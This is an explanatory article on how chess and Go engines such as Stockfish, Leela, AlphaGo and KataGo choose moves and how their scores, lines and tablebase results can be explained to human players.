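# Explaining the Moves of Superhuman Game Engines to Human Players

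## How engines choose moves, and what an explanation must do

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game. The strongest engines for chess, Go and poker beat the best human players, who use them to prepare openings, check finished games and look for new ideas. An engine gives its user a move and some numbers, but no reason for the move. Explaining an engine's move means finding the reason, putting it in terms a human player can follow, and checking that it is correct.

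Chess engines are much stronger than human players. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine and one of the strongest, think the gap can hardly be measured any more, because a human would first have to score a handful of draws and wins against the program. Björnsson (2024), a computer scientist who surveyed work on explaining chess programs, argued that the pursuit of strength had held back the development of engines that can explain their decisions.

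Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion, said in a 2026 interview with Theo Wait of the chess site Lichess that humans can no longer argue with engines. They can still disagree, he said, "but we have lost the ability to explain why". *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the remark from the video recording. Lichess's edited excerpts omit it.

Human players, like engines, can find good moves without giving reasons for them. In a 2023 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Anand said that in his early play he very often found the correct move and did not really know why. But a human player can go back to the position and look for the reason, and other players can question him about it. An engine left running longer produces only more moves and numbers. Anand told Wait that a player in an unfamiliar opening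 who has only the engine's suggestions is "60% of the way" and still misses many details. In *We're flooded with information, the key is making sense of it*, an April 2026 ChessBase interview, he suggested that a real understanding of a few things is probably what now separates the top players.

### Rules and notation

In chess, White and Black take turns moving on a board of 64 squares. An attack on the king is a check, and a check with no escape is checkmate, which ends the game. A player who is not in check but has no legal move is stalemated, and the game is a draw. A pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, nearly always a queen. Players value a knight or a bishop at about three pawns, a rook at five and a queen at nine. A sacrifice is a move that gives up material on purpose.

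Each chess square has a letter, a to h from White's left, and a number, 1 to 8 from White's side. Players write a move as the piece's letter (K for king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight, nothing for a pawn) followed by the square it goes to. An x marks a capture, a plus sign marks a check, and O-O marks castling, a single move that shelters the king beside a rook. A numbered chess move covers one turn by each side, so programmers count single turns, called half-moves or plies.

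*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) includes the line d1Q+, Kxd1, Kxe3, Kc2. A black pawn reaches d1, becomes a queen and gives check. White's king captures it, Black's king captures a rook on e3, and White's king steps to c2. Black has traded a pawn for a rook.

In Go, the players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who fills the last empty point next to an enemy group removes that group from the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and White, who plays second, gets extra points to compensate. A stone on the third line from the edge tends to secure territory along the side, and a stone on the fourth tends to build influence towards the centre. Every stone counts as one move, so "move 37" means the 37th stone, which is Black's.

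### Engines that search many lines

A search engine tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply. At some point it stops and gives every position it has reached an evaluation, a single number for who stands better and by how much. It then works backwards. Where White is to move it takes the highest number among the continuations, since White would choose that one, and where Black is to move it takes the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax. For one move and one reply, the value of White's position is

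max over White's moves m of (min over Black's replies r of e(m, r)),

where e(m, r) is the evaluation after both. The number that arrives at the top is the engine's evaluation of the position on the board. The path it came along is the main line, which Stockfish's *General terms* defines as the sequence of moves that the engine considers best and therefore expects.

Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black's replies lead to +0.4 and +0.1. After the second, they lead to −2.0 and +3.0. The first move is worth +0.1 and the second −2.0, so the engine plays the first. Once it finds the −2.0 reply, it can skip the +3.0 reply, because the second move is already worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the result of the search.

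Chess has too many possible move sequences for a complete search. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, ten half-moves give nearly three quadrillion sequences. The Stockfish developers estimate that plain minimax would get no deeper than eight or perhaps ten half-moves, even at millions of positions a second.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, addressed the problem with special hardware. Its builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it searched an average of 126 million positions a second in the longer searches of that match. In three minutes it covered every line to a depth of about twelve half-moves, and it went deeper where one side's moves forced the other's replies. Its evaluation used over 8,000 features, each with an adjustable weight. Many had names that any club player would know, such as king safety,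 passed pawns and trapped pieces.

An evaluation of this kind helps an explainer because the builders can trace a score back to named terms. It also rules out explanations based on features the machine does not evaluate. The chips of an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, could not recognise bishops of opposite colours, a feature that chess players know makes a draw much more likely. Without the software patch that the team added, any account of that machine's moves in those terms would have been false, however sensible it sounded. Named terms may still not explain a move to a player, because they describe a position a dozen or more half-moves ahead of the one on the board.

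In addition to alpha-beta pruning, Stockfish saves effort by dropping or shortening branches that look unpromising, and it lengthens those that look important, such as checks. For a search to depth d, its developers measure the effect by taking the d-th root of the number of positions searched, which gives the average number of moves considered at each step. For Stockfish 15.1 at high depths, this average is about 1.5. As a result, Stockfish sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found earlier. An explainer should therefore not assume that the engine has refuted every move it did not choose, even at depth 50.

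The evaluation inside Stockfish has changed as well. Until 2020 it was a formula that experts had written using chess concepts. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network in its place, which the developers had trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The network computes its evaluation from basic inputs, such as piece positions. Only parts of it need updating after a typical move, so it runs fast enough for a search of this size. In 60,000 quick test games, it scored 63% against the old formula, a gain of about 93 points of Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. The developers deleted the formula in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation. King safety may well affect the network's evaluation, but the code no longer has a line for it that a person could read.

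### Engines that let networks guide the search

The older method worked poorly for Go, which has hundreds of possible moves per turn and no simple count of material from which to build an evaluation. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to narrow the search. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi and Go purely by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero (Leela), built by volunteers, is a chess engine that follows AlphaZero's design, and KataGo is a similar free engine for Go.

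These engines use a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being the one to play, and a value network, which estimates the expected result from a position. AlphaZero combines the two in one network. The networks guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The networks then give move probabilities and a value for that position, and the search averages the value into the record of each move that led there.

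The record for a move holds its policy probability P, its visit count N and its average value Q. At each step the search takes the move for which

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

is largest, where T is the total number of visits to all the moves at that point and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second favours moves that the policy network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as the visits mount up.

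To illustrate the balance with invented numbers, let c be 1.5 and T be 100. One move has a policy probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average value of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61. Another has a probability of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.56, so its total is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. The next trip goes to the second move. If its value holds up, it will keep collecting visits and may end with the most, in which case the engine plays it despite its low policy probability.

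AlphaZero's training repeatedly adjusted the network towards the results of its own searches, so that, as Bhaskar and colleagues describe it, the network could reproduce those results without searching. They call the Leela network they worked with near-superhuman without any search. When such a network picks a move in one pass, there is no main line behind the choice, and any grounds for it lie in the numbers inside the network.

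The Leela network has 15 layers, and each layer holds 1,024 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. That makes 983,040 activations for a single position.

### What an explainer has to work with

| Trace | Search engine, such as Stockfish | Network engine, such as Leela or KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A score in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn | An expected result, or chances of a win, draw and loss |
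| Main line | Best moves for both sides under minimax | The most visited moves for both sides |
| Other moves | Scores for several moves, if the user asks for them | Policy probability, visit count and average value for each move |
| Inside the network | Activations of a small network | Activations of a large network |
| Stated reason | None | None |

An engine's raw output is terse, and Bhaskar and colleagues call such engines "silent experts". Lucidar's tutorial *How to use Stockfish in command line* shows the output for the starting position at a depth of one half-move: a score of 2 centipawns, 27 positions examined, and the move g1f3, a knight moving from g1 to f3. Asking for several candidate moves at once somewhat lowers the quality of the best one, because the engine must divide its search among them. Websites add words such as "blunder" and "brilliant" to Stockfish's scores, though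 many players take them for the engine's verdict.

### Three tests for an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually led the engine to its choice. For Stockfish, that means the lines it searched and the evaluations at their ends. For Leela, it also includes whatever the network computed about the position before the search began. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, since a strong player can find a plausible reason for almost any good move. Cui and colleagues use "faithful" in a weaker sense, applying it to any description that lets a player who reads it pick the engine's moves. Under that definition, even a wrong reason counts as faithful if it leads the player to those moves.

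An explanation must also be short enough to hold in mind. Cui and colleagues wrote out the engine's plan for chess puzzles as a tree, with the engine's best move at each of its turns and a fixed number of the opponent's replies. With six replies at each turn, some trees were too long for the input of o3, the OpenAI language model that was to read them, and far too long for a person to follow at the board.

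Finally, the explanation should help in positions the player has not seen. Opponents often leave the main line, and a player who has only memorised it then has no guidance.

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show the tests coming apart. Cui and colleagues give five rules for the player who moves second:

1. Win if you can.
2. Otherwise stop the opponent from winning.
3. Otherwise take the centre.
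4. Otherwise take a corner.
5. Otherwise take a side.

This list of rules is easy to remember. Following it leads to a draw when the opponent opens in the centre, and someone who had watched only those games could take it for a full account of how a perfect program plays. But it can lose when the opponent opens in a corner. A player following the rules takes the centre, the opponent takes the opposite corner, and the player takes one of the two remaining corners, threatening to win. The opponent blocks in the last corner, which creates two threats at once, and the player can stop only one. Taking a side square instead of the third corner would have saved the draw, because the opponent's forced block would not have created two threats.

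The list is short, but it fails in positions it was not drawn from. It is also unfaithful if the perfect program searches every game to its end and never ranks corners above sides. A printout of that program's search would be faithful and cover every position, but noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, too many for a person to learn from.

How much each test matters depends on who wants the explanation. A coach may accept a rule that improves a pupil's play even if nothing in the engine corresponds to it. Someone checking whether a flaw in the network caused the engine's choice needs an explanation that is true of the engine, because a false one would hide the flaw.

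### The order of work

It makes sense to start with the easiest steps. The first is to check the score, since a small difference between the engine's move and the player's may leave little to explain. The next is to show a line of play, or a picture of the board that marks what stands out in the engine's numbers. Both come straight from the engine's output, and the line may fully explain a tactical move, one that a short forcing sequence justifies.

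When the engine's output does not explain a move on its own, someone has to state a plan in words. This is the first step at which the explainer adds something the engine did not produce, so the plan needs to be checked before anyone teaches it. If the claim is that a knight belongs on a certain square because no pawn can chase it away, the explainer can add a pawn that can, run the engine again, and see whether it still chooses the move. A reason that passes this test can then become a rule or a concept for other positions. Finally, the explainer gives the player new positions, including some where the opponent leaves the expected line, and compares the player's moves with those they chose before hearing the explanation.

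## Reading the engine's score

A chess engine's score of +0.75 is its evaluation of the last position in the main line. The plus sign means that White is better, and 0.75 means 75 centipawns, or three quarters of a pawn. The engine discards almost everything else in the search before the user sees the score. A player who asks why White is better is therefore asking about a position that may be twenty half-moves ahead.

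### Named terms and networks

Stockfish's old formula added up separate terms that a user could inspect. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gave White +100 for an extra pawn, +30 for mobility (how many squares the pieces can reach) and −55 for king safety. The total is +75, and a coach could tell a pupil that White has an extra pawn and more mobile pieces but a less safe king. Another position might also total +75 with equal material and an exposed black king, so a user would need the separate terms to tell the two positions apart.

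The network that replaced the formula has no such terms. Stockfish 19, the latest major release, adds inputs for pairs of pawns. According to the release announcement, the developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored, so the training targets were that network's scores.

From 2020 to 2023 Stockfish kept the formula for positions that material had nearly decided, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. The developers had also hoped that the old code would supply ideas for the network or the search, which did not happen. It made up about a quarter of the program, and deleting it cost roughly two Elo points, according to the developers' note in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. (Next Chess Move is a site that compiles and tests each development version.)

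Stockfish's documentation dates the deletion to August 2023, but developers removed the formula from the development version a month earlier. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Soszynski gave the date as 11 July, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) records a clean-up of the leftover code two days later. Stockfish 16.1 was the first official release without the formula.

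Some users objected. In another post in *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, a developer of the related engine ShashChess argued that the old formula had about a dozen factors that match the way people think and that users could switch on and off, whereas the network combines thousands of unknown ones. The complaint is fair as far as teaching goes, but a coach who uses an old Stockfish to explain a new one's score gets the reasons of a different and much weaker evaluator.

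### Converting a score into chances

Centipawns are a poor guide to how much a score matters, because the same difference in centipawns means different things at different points on the scale. Lichess gives the example of losing 300 centipawns, which is a major blunder in an equal position but makes almost no difference in a position already won or lost.

Lichess converts the score to a win percentage with this formula:

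Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

Lichess converts an engine's score to a win percentage with a formula that simplifies to 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)). A score of +0.50 (50 centipawns) gives 54.6%, +1.00 gives 59.1%, and +3.00 gives 75.1%. A fall from 0.00 to −3.00 lowers the percentage by 25 points, while a fall from +10.00 to +7.00 lowers it by fewer than 5. Lichess uses these percentages, rather than centipawns, to decide which moves to label as mistakes or blunders.

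The constant comes from human games. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), a project page by the programmer who fitted it, describes using 75,000 data points from June 2022 Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time limit was at least eight minutes.

Despite its name, the formula gives an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. White's and Black's percentages always add up to 100, so draws have no percentage of their own.

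Stockfish, by contrast, has scaled its output since November 2022 so that +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning in games against itself with 60 seconds a side plus 0.6 seconds per move. The developers introduced the scale because the network's numbers had drifted away from the value of a pawn. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) gives the score for a 50% chance of winning as 113 centipawns in June 2020, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022. The same advantage would therefore have received a higher score in later versions.

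The developers have to refit the scale as the engine changes. On 1 September 2026 they cut its main constant from 385 to 304, so that a position that had shown about +0.78 now shows about +1.00. The change affected only the displayed figures, as the note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) points out. The note also gives the spread of the new curve, 0.199, from which a reader can work out the chances. With x as the score in pawns, the chance of winning is

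1 / (1 + exp((1 − x) / 0.199)),

and the chance of losing is the same expression with −x in place of x. At 0.00 each side wins about 0.7% of the time and 98.7% of games are draws, which matches the draw rate in the developers' note. These figures hold when the pieces and pawns left on the board are worth 58 pawns in total, against 78 at the start. The stage of the game matters because, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) noted, a score of +1 in the early middlegame is more likely to lead to a win than the same score in a late endgame.

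Lichess's 59% at +1.00 may look more favourable than Stockfish's 50%, but the two numbers measure different things. Stockfish's 50% counts only wins. Nearly all the other games are draws, so its expected score at +1.00 is about 75%. A fair comparison has to use expected scores throughout:

| Engine's score | Online players rated 2300 or more | Grandmasters | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
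| +0.50 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 53.7% |
| +1.00 | 59.1% | 68.0% | 75.0% |
| +3.00 | 75.1% | 90.6% | almost 100% |

The grandmaster column uses a Lichess-type curve that the blogger jk_182 fitted to about 4,500 recent games in which one player was rated over 2500 and the ratings were less than 50 points apart. In *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, he warned that the curve overestimates the expected score from +3 upwards.

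Most of the difference between the columns comes from who is playing. Stockfish hardly ever loses from +1.00 and wins practically every game from +3.00, while people sometimes draw or lose from such positions. At +0.50 the engine scores slightly less than the online players, because its equally strong opponent nearly always draws. Some of the difference also comes from the units, because Lichess fitted its constant before the 2022 rescaling, when a displayed pawn was worth less. If the scores in its sample came from the Stockfish versions of that spring and summer, today's +1.00 corresponds to between 62% and 65% for the same players.

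Leela's developers have adopted the same convention. Lc0 (2023), a post on version 0.30 of the engine, adds that +1.00 is roughly the value of removing one of White's centre pawns, or one of Black's edge pawns, from the starting position. A full point is therefore still worth about a pawn at the start of the game, even though neither engine calculates its score by counting pawns.

A very large score may indicate a win found through an endgame tablebase, a database of exact results, rather than an evaluation. Since version 16, Stockfish has shown 200.00 on entering a position that a tablebase lists as won. A score of 199.50 means that the engine has found a forced way to reach such a position in 50 half-moves.

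### What 0.00 can hide

Two positions that both score 0.00 can be very different to play. In one, the pawns are locked, neither side can make progress, and any sensible move holds the draw. In the other, White is under attack and has only one move at each turn that does not lose. Minimax takes the highest score at each of White's turns, which is 0.00 whether one move reaches it or thirty do. If the defender needs to find five such moves in a row and finds each one four times out of five, the defence succeeds only about a third of the time. Lichess gives the same caution about its accuracy figures, noting that Stockfish can evaluate whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find.

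The simplest check is to look at the engine's second and third choices. If they also score 0.00, the draw is easy. If the second choice scores −4.00, only one move holds the draw, and the explanation has to begin with that move because the position's score alone doesn't reveal it.

Separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss give some of the information that a single score leaves out. Leela's networks have predicted the three outcomes separately since 2019. Before that they predicted a single expected score, as Stockfish's evaluation still does. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample output with a score of 33 centipawns and chances of 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss. The expected score is 55.7%, the same as for a position with an 11.4% chance of a win, an 88.6% chance of a draw and no risk of losing. A player would prefer the sample position when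 they need a win and the other when they need only a draw.

The same post compares two drawn games from the final of a 2020 season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a competition between programs. In game 53, Stockfish showed 0.0 from move 22 to the end, while Leela put the probability of a draw below 50% until about move 50 and gave both sides real winning chances. In game 71, Leela estimated an almost certain draw from early on.

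Stockfish can also display win, draw and loss figures, but they add much less information. It calculates them from the score and the amount of material, so two positions at 0.00 with the same material get identical figures, even if one is harder to hold.

Leela's figures describe games between strong engines. At its default settings, Leela gives about a 58% chance of a draw from the starting position. Version 0.30 lets the user enter the two players' ratings, and Leela then adjusts the chances to match, which gives more realistic odds for a game between club players. This does not weaken the search, though, and the Lc0 project cautions that the engine will still find tactical combinations beyond the players' strength. If the defender needs one of those combinations to draw, the adjusted odds will still overstate the defender's chances.

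### Winning chances and points in Go

Go adds a complication because its games end with a margin. An engine can report the probability of winning or the score lead, which is the predicted winning margin in points.

The lead in points and the winning probability can move quite differently. A one-point lead is worth little early in the game, because so much can still happen, but twenty moves from the end it is close to a win. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) explains that the winning probability therefore drifts towards 0% or 100% while the lead stays the same. In a game with a large handicap, Black's lead shrinks steadily while Black's winning probability stays above 90%, until the lead disappears and the probability collapses. The cause is a long series of small losses, but someone who sees only the collapse will look for one terrible move. Late in a close game, a two-point mistake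 can also swing the probability from one extreme to the other. Strong players judge moves in points, so "this move lost two points, and White was only one ahead" is a better explanation than a fall of 60 percentage points.

AlphaGo and its direct successors were trained with one reward for a win and another for a loss, regardless of the margin. If one move wins by 2.5 points and another by half a point, and both are certain to win, such a program rates them equally and may play either. Players therefore saw a machine stronger than any human give away points near the end of the game. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and someone who saw only the result could easily have thought the game was close.

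Players argued over how to interpret such moves. In the 2016 forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, one side held that playing smaller moves when ahead is risky, because a later mistake could be bigger than the remaining margin. A strong amateur replied that professionals also play to reduce uncertainty when they think they are ahead. Both points make sense for human play, but neither necessarily explains a particular AlphaGo move. If every candidate wins with near certainty, the program may have had no reason to prefer one. An explainer who claims that it gave up a point for safety needs to show that the larger move had a lower winning probability.

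The Go program SAI, which can aim for a larger margin, gave researchers a way to measure the effect. *SAI* (2019) reports a test using 20 games that the program won on a 9-by-9 board and 20 that Leela Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaGo Zero, won against the same weak opponent. Two strong amateurs reviewed the games in shuffled order, with the names removed, and judged whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves. They found none in 18 of SAI's games and none in 11 of Leela Zero's. The sample is small, and the amateurs were weaker than the programs they judged, but they could probably recognise a wasted point in a simple endgame.

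Training a program on the margin alone would make it weaker. For example, a move that wins by half a point 95% of the time and loses by half a point otherwise has an average margin of +0.45. Another move that wins by 60 points 30% of the time and loses by 10 otherwise averages +11. A program that maximised the average would choose the second move and lose most of its games. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) gives this reason for not using the raw margin as a reward. The example also shows how an engine can report a positive score lead for a side that will probably lose.

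KataGo maximises a value for winning plus a smaller value for points, which levels off as the margin grows. At the start of each search it re-centres the points part on the lead its network currently expects, so an extra point still counts even in a game it has practically won. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which introduced the program, the developers designed it this way partly to make it more useful for analysing human games. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) used KataGo for that purpose because the winning probabilities from programs that maximise only the chance of winning fluctuate wildly when the score is close. KataGo reports the winning probability, the score lead and ownership maps, which estimate who will hold each point of the board at the end.

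### Dividing the score among the pieces

One method replaces the lost terms by dividing a chess score among the pieces on the board. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) adapts a technique based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a result among the members of a team. The method uses the Lichess formula to convert Stockfish's score to a winning chance for White, removes pieces in every combination, and has the engine evaluate each remaining position. With only the two kings left, the chance is 50%.

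His first example has a white rook on e4, a white rook on e3 and a black queen on c6, with White to move. The engine gives the following chances:

| Pieces on the board besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---|
| Both rooks and the queen | 50% |
| Rook e4 and the queen | 27.7% |
| Rook e3 and the queen | 28.3% |
| The queen | 1.7% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Rook e3 | 98% |
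| None | 50% |

The queen's share is found by adding the three pieces one at a time, in each of the six possible orders. White's chance falls by 48.3 points when the queen comes first, 49.7 when it comes last, 70.6 when it comes after only the e4 rook, and 69.7 when it comes after only the e3 rook. The average over the six orders is −56 points. The same procedure gives each rook +28. The shares add up to zero, which is the difference in White's chance between the full position and the bare kings.

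A share is an average over many positions, most of which differ from the one on the board. Removing the e3 rook from the actual position lowers White's score by 22.3 points, not 28. Spinnato warns against reading a share as the effect of removing the piece or as advice to move it.

The results often agree with a chess player's intuition. In one endgame a white rook with open lines gets +56 points, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns is worth only 32 to Black. In another position a white pawn on f4 has a negative share because it blocks White's own rook, and White could give checkmate if the pawn were gone. This is useful to point out to a pupil, although the engine's score in the actual game may have had nothing to do with that checkmate.

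Some of the positions the method creates could never occur in a game. Suppose a white bishop on b5 attacks a black knight on c6, with an empty square on d7 and the black king on e8 behind it. If the method removes the knight on White's turn, the bishop gives check while White is to move, which the rules forbid. Spinnato's program then gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, the program assigns it a score of 50%. Part of the knight's share may therefore reflect a free move for Black, or the 50% score, which no engine produced.

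The method gives the king no share of the score, since engines cannot evaluate a board without one. In a 2015 game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov, the best move was a quiet king move to g1, and the method cannot credit the king for that move's importance.

The number of combinations doubles with each piece. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, and most middlegames have more. Analyzing a position with 14 takes about five minutes on a laptop, with Stockfish spending a tenth of a second on each altered position. Spinnato has not yet tested whether the shares help people learn.

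## Showing a line or stating a plan: tactical moves, strategic moves and endgame tables

A player who asks why the engine chose a move usually wants to know what is wrong with the move they would have played. Dividing the score among the pieces does not help much with that question. The explanation has to begin by comparing the two moves, which also shows whether a line of moves is enough or the player needs a plan in words.

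### Choosing the move to compare

The simplest way to find the comparison move is to ask the player. When the player isn't available, as when a coach prepares a lesson or a website annotates a game, a program can predict the move. Maia is a family of neural networks trained on Lichess games to predict human moves. Each of the original versions learned from players near one rating, between 1100 and 1900, and estimates how likely such a player is to choose each legal move. Maia does not search, because it is meant to reproduce people's choices, including their mistakes. The original versions predict the exact move about half the time, so a coach should treat the prediction as a guess about players of that rating, not about one pupil.

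The engine's second choice is often a poor move to compare with its first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first choice scores +1.20, the second +1.15, and the move most players at the pupil's level would make −0.30. Comparing the top two moves explains nothing because they are practically equal. Comparing the first choice with the popular move gives the explainer a difference of a pawn and a half to explain.

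The explainer then plays the comparison move on the board and lets the engine answer for the opponent. If the score barely changes, the player's move was fine too, and the explainer should say so. If the engine answers with checks, captures and direct threats, and the line soon ends in checkmate or a loss of material, the move the engine recommended is tactical and the line explains it. The line can stop at the first position where the player sees the damage without help. If the line instead continues through ordinary-looking moves while the score stays half a pawn lower, extending it by ten more moves won't help, and the explainer has to find a plan.

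The search depth at which the engine's move stands out gives a further hint. Jansen (1992), in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, plotted the evaluations of several candidate moves against search depth, in a 1991 game between the grandmasters Vassily Ivanchuk and Artur Yusupov, to show how easily a player could confuse the best move with the others. If the engine's move stands out after a few half-moves, the reason for it probably lies within them. A move that stands out only at great depth may rest on a long combination or on a strategic advantage, so the explainer still has to look at the line.

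### A tactical move: one line and a name

White has a king on g1, queen on c4, knight on f7 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, rook on f8, queen on b2 and pawns on a7, g7 and h7. White begins with Nh6+, which gives check from both the knight and the queen, since the knight no longer blocks the queen's diagonal. No single capture stops both checks, so the king has to move, and h8 is its only square. The engine then plays Qg8+, putting the queen where the rook can take it.

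A player who would never consider that move may prefer Nf7+, a check that gives up no material. Black replies Kg8, returning to the starting position, so White has gained nothing.

After Qg8+ the king cannot take the queen because the knight on h6 guards g8, so Black has to play Rxg8. Then Nf7 is checkmate, because Black's own rook and pawns fill every square next to the king and the rook no longer guards f7. Chess players call this a smothered mate, and the name helps the player find the idea again. The line Nh6+ Kh8, Qg8+ Rxg8, Nf7 is a complete proof because Black had only one legal reply at each turn.

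The name is useful only if the player also knows the conditions under which the pattern works. If Black's queen stood on b7 instead of b2, the same sequence would end with the queen taking the knight on f7, and White would have lost a queen and a knight for nothing. If instead the rook stood on e8 rather than f8, the king could answer Nh6+ by going to f8, where Qf7 is checkmate. The explainer would then have to show two lines, which is still easy.

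A pattern's name alone probably does little to help a player who does not already know the pattern. When Cui and colleagues gave language models only the names of the themes in chess puzzles, the models' play typically improved little.

### Why a strategic move needs more than a line

In most positions the opponent has more than one plausible reply. If there are b plausible replies at each of n turns, and the player has one fixed answer to each, there are bⁿ lines. Three replies at each of five turns make 3⁵ = 243 lines, and the player needs 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 answers to be ready for all of them. Counting all 35 or so legal replies at each turn would give more than 52 million lines.

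The main line is only one possible continuation. Even if the opponent chooses the expected move seven times out of ten, the game has only about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of following the main line for five turns. A good result at the end of that line is also weak evidence that the first move was good, since the opponent may have had a better move along the way, or an equally good one that leads to a different kind of position.

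Deep Blue made a famous quiet move in the second game of its 1997 match against Kasparov. On move 36 its queen could have gone to b6, attacking a bishop and two pawns, and a human player would naturally look at that first. Black's best chance would then have been to push his pawn from e5 to e4, opening the diagonal from his bishop on d6 to h2, next to White's king. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns on b5 and then played Be4 on move 37, blocking the e5 pawn with its bishop.

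Be4 captured nothing, but White's queen and rook came in along the a-file over the next few moves, and Kasparov resigned on move 45 with material still level. Analysts soon argued that he could have drawn from the final position, so White's advantage had been small as well as slow to appear.

A plan covers more of these lines than any single line does. For Be4, the plan might be to stop the e-pawn from advancing and then enter on the a-file. Whichever move Black chooses, a player who understands this plan can ask whether the pawn can now advance and whether the a-file is still open. The plan still has to be checked against the engine, since Deep Blue may have rejected the queen move for some other reason found in its search. AlphaZero's sacrifices for long-term pressure raise the same difficulty.

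The explainer also has to decide which replies to show with the plan. In their trees for chess puzzles, Cui and colleagues usually kept the engine's three highest-ranked replies at each turn. This needs little computing time and leaves out most pointless lines. But it assumes a strong opponent, while a club player is more likely to face the replies that Maia would predict.

An engine's strongest defence is not always the hardest for people to meet. Jansen tested this in the ending of king and queen against king and rook, where exact tables give the best move in every position. He programmed the side with the rook to prefer moves that were likely to provoke mistakes. His subjects made larger errors on average against this program than against one that followed the table. An explanation for a player who wants to win such endings should therefore cover the tricky replies as well as the best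 ones.

### Exact answers without reasons

Endgame tablebases take the difficulty to its limit, because their answers are exact and contain no evaluation at all. To build one, a program starts from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and works backwards. It marks the positions where White can give checkmate at once, then those where every Black move leads to a marked position, and so on until it finds no new ones. The distance D to checkmate, in White's moves, follows two rules:

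- With White to move, D = 1 + the smallest D among the positions White can reach.
- With Black to move, D = the largest D among the positions Black can reach.

This is the minimax procedure again, with exact distances in place of estimates. Some tables count the distance to a decisive capture instead of checkmate, but work the same way. If the best move reaches a position at distance 20 and another reaches one at distance 23, the second move also wins but takes three moves longer.

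Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, calculated the size of an endgame table for king and two bishops against king and queen. Allowing for the board's symmetry, there are 462 ways to place the two kings. Each bishop has the 32 squares of its colour and the queen has 64 squares, so the total is 462 × 32 × 32 × 64 = 30,277,632 positions. One byte per position is enough to store the number of moves to the win. The only way they knew to validate such a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two.

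The complete reason for a move from an endgame table is the set of all lines from the position to the end of the game, which nobody can remember. The move has no hidden reason, such as a feature inside a neural network, that an explainer could get wrong.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term "human window" for the range of methods that people can follow. People can learn a moderate number of rules and calculate a moderate number of moves, so a method falls outside the window if it stores too much, like a table with 30 million entries, or calculates too much, like Deep Blue. Michie and Hayes-Michie wanted rules that both computers and people could interpret, and they thought it dangerous to automate tasks such as air-traffic control without such rules.

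### Two bishops against a knight

In October 1984 A. J. Roycroft, an English endgame specialist and the editor of the magazine EG, set out to learn the ending of king and two bishops against king and knight. In an earlier test, he had played the winning side of king and rook against king and knight without error, according to an endgame table. He chose the new ending because he expected it to be too complex for a specialist to master thoroughly without help.

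Endgame books had listed two bishops against a knight as a draw, based on a defence that Kling and Horwitz published in 1851. In this defence, the knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, with its king beside it. In 1983, a table by Ken Thompson of Bell Labs showed that the bishops win from all but a few elementary or bizarre positions.

Roycroft first studied the ending with only twelve sample variations from the table, then played against the table. Later he had unlimited access to it and played again. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he achieved at least partial mastery of the ending but could not master all of it.

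His description of one of the longest wins shows which parts he could put into words. He divided it into five phases:

1. White frees a restrained king or bishop, which may take a dozen moves.
2. Black retreats from the centre and sets up the Kling and Horwitz defence, in about 14 moves.
3. White reaches one of only four known positions that drive Black's king out of the defence for good, in about 8 moves.
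4. Black's king and knight look for safety in the open and repeatedly come close to it, for more than 20 moves.
5. Black loses the knight, in the remaining 12 moves or so.

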